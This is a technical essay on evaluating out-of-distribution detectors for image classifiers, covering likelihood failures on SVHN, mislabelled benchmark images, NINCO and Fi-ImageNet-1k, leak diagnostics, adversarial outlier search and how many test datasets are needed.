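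To test this, they fitted a straight line of AUROC against distance for each dataset. For the three scores, the 95% confidence intervals of the two intercepts didn't overlap. The intercept is the line's value at distance zero, so this comparison is rather indirect, and "equal distance" means equal according to one particular network. The direction agrees with their other results, though. When they treated sketches of known classes as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, all nine scores had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning that they usually rated a sketch of a known object as more foreign than a photograph of an unknown one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.464 for the largest-probability score down to 0.263 for one based on nearest neighbours.

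The ResNet-50 recognised one picture of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and every score rated it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the model still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But the energy score now rated it as more familiar than only 83.7% of those images, and the figures for ViM and ReAct fell to 61.6% and 61.4%. One picture can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a change in framing can change a score substantially while the label and the prediction stay the same.

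### The untrained-network control

Yang and colleagues then computed seven detection scores from each of five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training data, so no image is in-distribution or out-of-distribution for it. If its scores still separate two datasets, the difference can only come from raw properties of the images.

Strongly blurred ImageNet images scored as foreign, with AUROCs above 0.5. Very noisy images scored as familiar, with AUROCs below 0.5, and ImageNet-R images tended to as well. AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 0.5, which is good evidence that the dataset has few low-level differences from ImageNet-1K.

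An evaluator can turn this check into a control for any rejection table:

1. Build at least five networks with the detector's architecture and random weights.
2. Recompute everything the detector derives from ID images, such as class averages, using each untrained network.
3. Set a new threshold for each network on the usual calibration set, at the usual α.
4. Measure the rejection rates and AUROCs on the same test sets, and print them beside those of the trained detector.

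The clean rejection rate should be about α, because the calibration guarantee holds for any score. If the trained detector rejects 98% of the foreign dataset and the untrained ones reject about 5%, training produced the response. If the untrained ones also reject 98%, the result is not evidence of learned knowledge. The trained network may still have that knowledge, but it can't be detected with this dataset.

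Rejection rates alone can hide a shortcut, so step 4 includes AUROCs. Untrained networks rated noisy images as unusually familiar and would therefore reject few of them, but an AUROC far below 0.5 means that the noisy images are easy to distinguish. A test set with an AUROC that low is as suspect as one with an AUROC far above 0.5.

The control's random filters pick up blur and noise, but a trained network may have learned to respond to textures or colours that also vary between sources. A foreign dataset that passes the control can still contain such shortcuts, so the control complements a same-source test set but can't replace it.

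For SDIM-logit, the evaluator would replace the trained classifier with a random one, then train the small added network and set the thresholds as before. If this version also rejected nearly all of SVHN, the 98.54% rejection rate would depend little on what the original classifier had learned about animals and vehicles.

### House numbers that looked too familiar

SVHN became well known in the field because a seemingly principled way to detect foreign images failed on it. The method was to reject images that a generative model rates as improbable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, which computes likelihoods exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

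A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded CIFAR-10 test images at 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images at 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, SVHN images took about 3,300 fewer bits each on average, which means the model assigned them higher likelihoods. A detector that rejected images with low likelihoods would have accepted almost all of the SVHN images. PixelCNNs, VAEs and an average over five Glow models showed the same pattern, but a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

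Their explanation starts from a second-order approximation. Suppose the training data and the foreign data have the same average image. Then

> average log p(foreign) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ · Tr[ H · (Σ_foreign − Σ_training) ]

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image, Σ is the covariance of the pixel values, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. If the log-density curves downward from the average image, H is negative. The foreign data then gets the higher likelihood whenever it varies less. SVHN does vary less. Its variances in the three colour channels, summed over pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever parameters the model has learned.

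They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that their approximation is crude, but it predicts that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood. They tested this, and the likelihood did rise. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood.

### Failing an easy test and passing one

This episode is the best argument for keeping easy test sets. A house number is obviously not a frog, so a detector that accepts house numbers has a serious defect. Testing on SVHN exposed that defect in a whole family of methods, and researchers then worked out the cause.

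Passing the same test is much weaker evidence, because poor detectors can pass too. Suppose half of the candidate detectors are good, and 95% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones reject SVHN. A pass then raises the probability that a detector is good from 50% to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer used SVHN to tune the detector.

Easy datasets therefore work well as a minimum requirement. An evaluator can run several that are strange in different ways, including noise and flat colours, and treat any failure as a reason to stop and investigate. NINCO, a hand-cleaned test collection for ImageNet models, includes synthetic images for this purpose. The results are best reported separately from those on harder sets, because in an average the many near-perfect scores would hide a weak one.

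A failure counts only if the detector was supposed to reject the dataset, which isn't the case for SVHN if the classifier reads digits.

### Why one success doesn't predict the next

The typicality test was designed to catch foreign datasets that likelihood detectors had accepted, so it also rejects likelihoods that are too high. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues rejected 42% of SVHN pairs and 100% of SVHN batches of ten, at a clean rejection rate of 1%. But the test uses only the average likelihood. By their earlier account, SVHN's likelihood is unusual mainly because its pixels vary less, so the same low variance that made the older detectors fail would explain the new test's perfect score.

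CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs like CIFAR-10's but of 100 other classes, offers no such help. The same Glow model rejected only about 20% of its batches, even with 150 images in each. Averaging 150 likelihoods reveals very small shifts, so the shift here must be tiny. If the likelihoods are roughly normal with equal spread in both datasets, a 20% rejection rate at α = 1% implies that the datasets' mean likelihoods are only about 0.14 standard deviations apart. On single images, a shift of that size would hardly raise the rejection rate above α.

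Nalisnick and colleagues say the result is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, which violates an assumption of their test. But CIFAR-10 isn't a subset, since the two datasets have no class in common. (CIFAR-10's "truck" class excludes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-100 includes.) Even if the training data were a subset of the foreign data, that wouldn't by itself violate the assumption. The test can fail when the foreign source's typical images all lie within the model's typical set, but the foreign data could still contain many images outside that set. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets have similar low-level statistics and therefore similar likelihoods.

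After training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Glow assigned CIFAR images likelihoods that peaked at nearly the same value as those for portraits. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of new portraits. The two kinds of image look very different to a person, but the test uses only the likelihood, so any threshold low enough to reject the CIFAR images would have rejected the portraits as well.

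Table B's PixelCNN, which rejected every batch of MNIST digits and 1% of the NotMNIST letters, failed for the same reason. Its likelihoods for letters and for clothing overlapped almost perfectly. Other tests, applied to the same models and datasets, had the opposite pattern. Maximum mean discrepancy is a general test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The annulus method checks whether Glow's internal representation of an image lies at the distance from the centre where Gaussian draws concentrate. These are the shares of batches rejected at M = 10, with FashionMNIST as training data:

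| Model | Test | FashionMNIST, clean | MNIST | NotMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelCNN | Typicality | 4% | 100% | 1% |
| PixelCNN | Maximum mean discrepancy | 5% | 27% | 100% |
| Glow | Typicality | 2% | 100% | 69% |
| Glow | Annulus method | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The typicality test would have won for both models in a comparison that used only MNIST, and lost in one that used only NotMNIST. Neither dataset is easier to reject in general, because the difficulty depends on the detector as well as on the data.

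#### Noise can be harder than new classes

A detector that can catch subtle novelty won't necessarily catch gross novelty, as Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) found in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on some of CIFAR-100's classes and held out the rest as OOD data. They compared the largest-probability score on the held-out classes, on SVHN, and on images of random noise, repeating everything with 1,000 random seeds.

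SVHN was easier to detect than the held-out classes, as one would expect. The noise images tended to be harder to detect than the held-out classes, even though they look nothing like photographs. Results varied considerably from seed to seed. The experiment refutes the idea that performance on held-out classes sets a lower limit for performance on all stranger inputs. It covers only one score and one architecture, so it doesn't show that noise is generally hard to detect.

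We have no reason to expect such a limit with the largest-probability score, because training does not determine how much more probability the classifier assigns to one known class than to the others when the input is noise.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue more generally that using a classifier trained only on ID data for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed", because the classifier learns the features that separate its own classes and training does not reward it for learning any others. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.537.

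Li and colleagues also measured how much of the detection error comes from missing features and how much from using the wrong ones. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features and so has information no real detector has. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and they treat its remaining error as irreducible. They then recomputed the distance-based score using only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average.

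With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it substantially worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. This could explain the reversals between MNIST and NotMNIST. A detector has to weight some differences more than others, and the best weighting depends on foreign data that nobody has seen yet.

The obvious remedies have the same limitation. Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Larger models help, but slowly, and the largest one they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD.

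The argument also applies to generative models, and a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Deciding whether x is foreign requires comparing its probability under the training distribution with its probability under the foreign one, and a generative model estimates only the first. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID data are normally distributed around 0 and OOD data around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly rejects points far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the ID data badly, but it rejects the points furthest to the right and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC.

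The argument is convincing as a case against universal detectors. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept some region of possible inputs, so it will miss any foreign source inside that region. The argument goes too far as a case against detection in general. The oracle is linear, and a non-linear score could pick up differences it misses, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for its error. The largest-probability score also reached an average AUROC of 0.798 on ImageNet-OOD, where source differences give little help. A classifier's doubt about which known label applies is clearly correlated with novelty, though the two are different.

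Balachandran (2026) complements the paper in his response, *Decodable but Not Detectable*. He had measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a near-OOD test for a document classifier, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the foreign class, but memos were in both the classifier's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. After he removed them and retrained, the same detector reached 0.911. Some results that look hopeless therefore come from mistakes in the test's construction, which an evaluator can fix.

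The repaired tests still support the central claim of Li and colleagues. In all 19 of Balachandran's clean settings, a classifier trained with OOD labels could distinguish ID from OOD inputs, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The gap between the classifier and the best detector was small for memos (0.985 against 0.937) and large for messages from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware (0.882 against 0.60). The network contained the information needed to recognise the newsgroup messages, but extracting it required labelled OOD examples.

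## Choosing test sets that are hard and correctly labelled

A detector that catches inputs from one foreign source may miss those from another, so the result of an evaluation depends heavily on the choice of test sets. The sets have to be hard enough to distinguish good detectors from poor ones, and their labels have to be right. Harder sets are more likely to be mislabelled, because people also find it hard to tell the most difficult foreign classes from the known ones.

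A workable procedure is:

1. List the known classes with their synonyms and subtypes, and decide whether a known object in the background makes an image ID.
2. Include a few easy sets, such as blank images, noise and an unrelated dataset, and treat each as a test to pass or fail.
3. Collect near-OOD classes from the same kind of source as the training data (the same website, camera or hospital) and preprocess them identically.
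4. Look at every near-OOD image, and remove those that show a known class or that nobody can identify.
5. Search the training data for the foreign classes.
6. Run the detector with its threshold frozen, and report each set separately.

Most of the labour is in step 4. Existing benchmarks can save some of this work, but several of the popular ones skipped it.

### Near and far groups in OpenOOD v1.5

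Zhang and colleagues provide ready-made groups of test sets for several training sets. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs of 200 classes. The far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures (photographs of patterned surfaces) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so they differ mainly in their classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with known classes.

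For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21K categories. The far-OOD sets are Textures, OpenImage-O and a selection of plants from the nature website iNaturalist.

The table gives average AUROCs for each group, near-OOD first. Outlier Exposure has no ImageNet-1K result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
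| Largest probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | – |

On ImageNet-1K, the gap between the groups is large and changes which detector looks best. ViM beats the largest-probability score by 7.5 points on the far-OOD sets but loses to it by 3.9 points on the near-OOD sets. ASH, the best detector that works on an already trained ResNet-50, beats it by 10.5 points on far-OOD but only 2.1 points on near-OOD. Most of the apparent progress since the largest-probability score, the oldest method, is therefore on the easier far-OOD images.

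With CIFAR-100 as the training set, three of the four detectors did better on near-OOD than on far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues explain the Outlier Exposure result by its auxiliary training images, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. The other two detectors' results have no such explanation. Like the earlier result with noise images, they show that far-OOD inputs can be harder to detect than near-OOD inputs.

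The ImageNet-1K gap also comes partly from sorting those datasets by difficulty. Anything that lowers detectors' scores, including wrong labels, can put a dataset in the near-OOD group.

### Known classes in the foreign test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked at 400 random images from each of the out-of-distribution test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. In three of the sets, more than half the images were in-distribution.

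Some of these images came from categories that duplicate a known class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others came from a new category but also showed a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife or an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. Comparing class names can catch some of the duplicates but none of the stray objects.

Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured how much the contamination matters for EVA02-L, a strong current classifier. The table lists the shares found by Bitterwolf and colleagues, along with the FPR95 on each full dataset and on its cleaned sample for the best of 21 detectors in each case.

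| Test set | Images with a known class | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

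SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, is hard partly because some of its images contain known classes. It is still harder than the three far-OOD sets after those images are removed, so the near/far grouping holds, but the published size of the gap is unreliable.

#### Why contamination penalises good detectors

If a share c of a test set shows known classes, the measured FPR95 is

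> c × (share of known-class images accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of foreign images accepted)

Only the second term measures mistakes. Suppose one detector accepts 95% of the known-class images in Places and rejects every foreign one. Its measured FPR95 is 0.595 × 95%, or 56.5%. Another detector accepts half of the known-class images and 20% of the foreign ones. Its measured FPR95 is 37.9%, so it scores better than the first detector even though it wrongly accepts more foreign images.

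Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of this, using the largest-probability score with two classifiers. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, so accepting the image was right, but the benchmark counted it as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as a success. In a photograph of a flying fox, the transformer recognised oranges in the background. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, and the benchmark again counted this as a success.

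Contamination also hides differences between detectors. For a vision transformer on Species, cleaning lowered the FPR95 by 25.6 points for the largest-probability score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

These distortions will probably grow. Solving the formula with the figures in the table suggests that EVA02-L's detectors accepted only about 36% of the known-class images in Places and 59% of those in Species. These estimates are rough because the best detector differed between the full and cleaned sets. A future classifier that recognises more of the small and half-hidden objects will look worse on both test sets.

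### Checking every image: NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 foreign classes. They first chose classes that did not fit any keyword of any ImageNet class, because each ImageNet class has several keywords and annotators may have accepted a training picture that fitted only one. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because the keyword "orangutan" covers both species, even though the scientific name attached to ImageNet's orangutan class refers only to the Bornean one. They allowed northern elephant seals because these do not fit ImageNet's sea lion class.

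They then inspected every image themselves, displaying a classifier's five best guesses beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 classes. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the foreign object was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks.

NINCO keeps its classes separate, so a detector's errors can be measured for each class. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average FPR95 of all the combinations tested, 27.5%. It accepted none of the images in several classes, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, barn spiders and bagels. For a user who expects many images from one of these classes, the rate for that class is more relevant than the average.

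#### Unit tests with synthetic images

NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including all-black, all-white and all-grey ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR95 on that set is above 10%. They recommend reporting the number of failures next to the NINCO results and leaving the synthetic images out of any average.

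Some of the best detectors on natural photographs did badly on the unit tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With a ConvNeXt classifier, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the largest-probability score rejected them all. This weakness matters in practice because a covered lens or a broken camera can produce such images.

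A detector's results depend as much on the classifier as on the score. The vision transformer that did best on NINCO rejected all the black, white and grey images when paired with the Mahalanobis distance, but accepted every white one when paired with ViM. Small changes in the test also affect the results. With one version of ConvNeXt, ViM accepted 0.5% of single-colour images in assorted colours but 100% of black ones. An evaluator should therefore test each colour of blank image separately and repeat the tests whenever the classifier changes.

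### Foreign images from inside ImageNet

NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a detector might still recognise their source. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by building Fi-ImageNet-1k from ImageNet's own validation set.

They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these, annotators saw:

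- a description written by GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that another model ranked as most similar to the image
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators judged each image independently. To call it foreign, they had to name what it showed and confirm that no object from a known class appeared anywhere in it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image stayed in the set only if all three reached a consensus. This left 655 foreign images with 522 different labels. Another 962 images showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

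A single round of checking would have left many images wrongly labelled. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but the second check found an ImageNet class in 197 of them (42%).

#### Scores on Fi-ImageNet-1k

No combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. Among ordinary classifiers the best result was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a very large network that had learned from unlabelled images before Rozumnyi and colleagues trained a final layer on ImageNet. They tried 30 classifiers with 21 detectors each. With EVA02-L, the comparison with NINCO is:

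| Test set | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The FPR95 is 3.8 times as high, a difference far too large to blame on having only 655 images.

The results closest to 51% came from models that compare images with text. Such a model can use a list of labels for things outside the known classes. In the convention used here, the score is

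> score(x) = N / (K + N)

where K adds up exp(similarity / 0.01) between the image and each known class name, and N does the same for the outside labels. An image that matches an outside label better than any known name gets a high score.

The result depends mostly on the list of labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues found an average FPR95 across eight models of 74.6% with dictionary words chosen to be unlike the known classes, and 58.6% with 20 lookalikes per class suggested by GPT-5.4. With the 522 correct labels, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best single model reached 6.0%. No real detector could have the correct labels, but this result shows that the images are distinguishable in principle. The lookalikes did worse than the dictionary words on the iNaturalist plants, with an average FPR95 of 40.4% compared with 1.2%.

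#### Are these images too extreme?

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that someone once mistook for a known class. Its 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, and 358 of them show something closely related to the class they were originally given, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. An FPR95 of 64.4% on this set therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on typical foreign inputs, which would include far fewer lookalikes.

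The selection relied on people's mistakes, so it is less unfair than it may seem. By contrast, ImageNet-O, an older test set, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified, which puts detectors based on similar networks at a disadvantage. The 297 images that are not close relatives, which include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley", are also hard. The largest-probability score, averaged over the eight text-and-image models, had an FPR95 of 75.6% on them, not much better than the 83.1% on the close relatives.

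I would worry more about the training set.

ImageNet's training images were collected in the same way as its validation images, so they probably contain the same kinds of mistakes. If some black-footed cats are labelled "lynx" in the training set, the classifier has learned that such pictures show lynxes, and a low score for a new one accurately reflects the training data. Searching the training images for examples of the 522 labels would show how often this happens. Until someone does that, Fi-ImageNet-1k is most useful as the hardest test set in a suite, with its results reported alongside NINCO's but never averaged with them.

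### A foreign class that the model had learned

Balachandran's memo test, described above, is an extreme case of training data containing the same kind of document as the foreign test set. The detector's AUROC was 0.326 because its reference collection of ID documents contained memos. Deleting them and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Balachandran also corrected the test without retraining the model, by replacing memos as the foreign class with advertisements, which the model had not been trained on. This raised the AUROC to 0.936.

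He turned the episode into a diagnostic that needs no retraining of the network. It compares two measurements on the network's internal features:

1. Train a simple linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposedly foreign class from the ID inputs, and compute its AUROC on held-out examples.
2. Compute the AUROC of the best ordinary detector, which sees no foreign labels.

A supposedly new class was probably in the training data if a labelled classifier scores at least 0.95 at separating it and an ordinary detector scores below 0.65. The network has learned to tell the classes it was trained on apart, so the labelled classifier separates such a class almost perfectly. The ordinary detector separates it poorly because its reference collection includes that class. A class that is new but hard to detect is usually harder for the labelled classifier too.

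Balachandran tested the rule on 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean settings, using four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, which looked fairly foreign even when the reference collection included cats. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard even without a leak. The same pair caused the only alarm when he checked 24 standard combinations of training and test sets.

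After an alarm, evaluators can remove the suspect class from the reference collection and measure again. In the 20 deliberate leaks, this raised the best detector's AUROC from between 0.25 and 0.78 to between 0.81 and 1.00. The higher figures are not fair estimates of detection, because the network itself had still learned the class.

The diagnostic flagged the original memo leak in only two of five runs when applied to the network's internal features, as Balachandran recommends. It would also miss a foreign class that duplicates a known class still present in the ID test set, because the labelled classifier could not separate the two. Comparing the list of foreign classes with the list of training classes is simpler and would have revealed the memos immediately, so the diagnostic is best used as a second check.

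### Searching for foreign inputs that a detector accepts

Even a clean test set contains only some of the foreign images that could occur. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) propose EvG, a method that starts from a foreign dataset and searches for variations of it that the detector accepts.

The method needs a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Yoon and colleagues used three. One rotates, shifts, scales and shears a given foreign image, another changes its colours, and the third is a generative network that invents new images after training on the foreign dataset. The search moves through the possible values of z at random, favouring images with low scores. It treats z as if it had the probability density

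> p(z) ∝ exp(−score(g(z)) / T)

where T controls how strongly low scores attract the search. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to z. It always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape from dead ends. After 2,000 steps it keeps the image with the lowest score. The method needs only the detector's scores and no access to its internal workings.

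Yoon and colleagues applied EvG to detectors for CIFAR-10 that had seemed almost perfect on SVHN. These are the AUROCs on the original house numbers and on the worst variations found:

| Detector | Original SVHN | Rotated or shifted | Recoloured | Newly generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

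The three detectors performed almost equally on the original test set, but the search revealed clear differences between them. CSI probably leads because its training uses similar rotations and colour changes. For three other detectors with AUROCs above 0.93 on SVHN, the search found a generated image that scored as more familiar than all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

These figures describe the worst image found in each search, so they don't estimate how often a detector would accept a house number that happened to be rotated. They also depend on how many steps each search takes, so a fair comparison has to give every detector the same number. The 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps require ten million scores, which at the reported speeds would take about half an hour for Outlier Exposure and three days for CSI.

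Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers only variations of the chosen foreign dataset, so a detector that passes may still fail on another source. The generative network also sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic image. The researchers kept those images because noise is still foreign to CIFAR-10, but a detector's failure on noise is weak evidence of how it handles plausible inputs.

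The search can also produce mislabelled images. Variations of a house number will not look like a frog, but a generator trained on animals outside the known classes could produce an image that looks like a known species. A person should therefore check the lowest-scoring images before counting them as errors. The confirmed errors can be added to the test suite as a separate set, though they will be harder for the detector that the search targeted than for others. For instance, Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected most of the images that the other had missed.

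## How many datasets are needed and how to keep them out of tuning

SVHN's test set has 26,032 images, so SDIM-logit's rejection rate of 98.54% on it has a standard error of √(0.9854 × 0.0146 / 26,032), or 0.07 percentage points. The evaluator therefore knows the rejection rate for house numbers almost exactly. That precision doesn't help predict how often the detector will reject X-rays, cartoons or anything else from another source, because all 26,032 images show the same subject and were collected and preprocessed in the same way.

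SVHN's 26,032 test images count as one observation when estimating how much a detector's rejection rate varies between datasets. They give a precise rate for SVHN but almost no information about how much the rate would differ on other datasets. Balachandran's formula for dependent inputs also gives a single block of 26,032 images an effective sample size of 1.

Suppose an evaluator tests k datasets, chosen independently, and averages their detection rates. The variance of that average is

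> (variance between datasets + sampling variance within a dataset) / k

Adding images reduces only the second term. Adding datasets reduces both.

### How much datasets differ

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured both terms to check whether the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k were enough. For each pairing of eight classifiers with 14 other OOD datasets, they picked the detector with the lowest FPR95 on the full dataset. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from that dataset and computed the same detector's FPR95 on each.

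The average over the subsets was always within 0.13 points of the full-dataset figure. The standard deviation between subsets, averaged over the datasets, was 1.39 to 1.80 points, depending on the classifier, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. Changing the dataset therefore shifted the figure 7 to 11 times as much as redrawing the images.

Some of the spread between datasets arises because the older test sets contain images of known classes. For EVA02-L, the standard deviation across the 11 datasets that have cleaned samples is 14.5 points on the full datasets and 9.9 points on the cleaned samples. Random sampling explains only a small part of the remaining spread, so differences of about ten points between sources are real.

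If detection rates vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator who can check 10,000 images should spread them across many datasets. A single dataset of 10,000 images estimates the average detection rate with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Using 25 datasets of 400 images each reduces that to about 2 points, even though the rate for each dataset is less precise.

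A few hundred images per dataset are enough for most purposes. The standard error of a rejection rate measured on n images is at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 images, 2.5 for 400 and 1.95 for 655. The ranking of 21 detectors on a subset of 655 images had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking on the full dataset, so a few hundred images can also rank detectors roughly correctly, but they may not be enough to separate the best detector from the second-best.

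### The chance that the next source is worse

An average across datasets can hide one whose inputs the detector almost always accepts, so a cautious user will care more about the worst result. If a detector rejected at least 80% of the inputs from each of five foreign datasets, how likely is it to reject less than 80% from a sixth?

To decide how many datasets are needed, we can apply the ranking argument behind conformal p-values to datasets instead of images. If the k tested datasets and the next one are exchangeable, and the detector was fixed beforehand, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest detection rate. The chance that the next dataset has a lower rate than all the others is therefore 1/(k + 1), or less if rates can tie.

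With five datasets, the chance is one in six. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 datasets, which is also the minimum number of calibration inputs for a test at the 5% level.

Statisticians have developed this idea for data that come in groups. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats each group's distribution as a random draw from a population of distributions and makes predictions for a new group. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives the example of predicting an outcome for a child in a classroom that was not in the data. More children from the classrooms in the data don't make up for having few classrooms.

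The 1/(k + 1) figure is an average over possible choices of the k datasets. A particular five may happen to be easy, in which case far more than a sixth of all sources could be worse. If the datasets are independent draws, the chance that more than a share q of sources are worse than all k is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the last column:

| Datasets tested | Average chance that the next is worse than all of them | Share of sources that could be worse, at 95% confidence |
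| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | up to 95% |
| 5 | 17% | up to 45% |
| 9 | 10% | up to 28% |
| 19 | 5% | up to 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | up to 5% |

When a detector is tested on only one unrelated dataset, as in Table A, there is only a 50% chance that it will do at least as well on the next one. There is also no limit on how much worse it could do, as PixelCNN's results on MNIST and NotMNIST in Table B show.

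### Test sets that nobody sampled

Even these modest conclusions require datasets that represent the sources the detector's inputs will come from. In practice, researchers choose test sets because others have used them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still lists CIFAR-10 with SVHN and MNIST with FashionMNIST among the usual combinations for basic research. These pairs make it easy to compare results with older papers, but they weren't randomly sampled from any larger set of datasets.

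If the tested datasets are easier than the sources in deployment, the chance that the next one is worse can be as high as 100%. Testing 19 easy datasets doesn't help, because the 5% figure applies only to a twentieth dataset chosen the same way.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten exchangeable datasets and publishes the five best results. The result on a new dataset has a 6/11 (55%) chance of falling below all five, because it does so unless it ranks among the top five of the eleven. A reader who sees only the published five would calculate a chance of 1/6 (17%).

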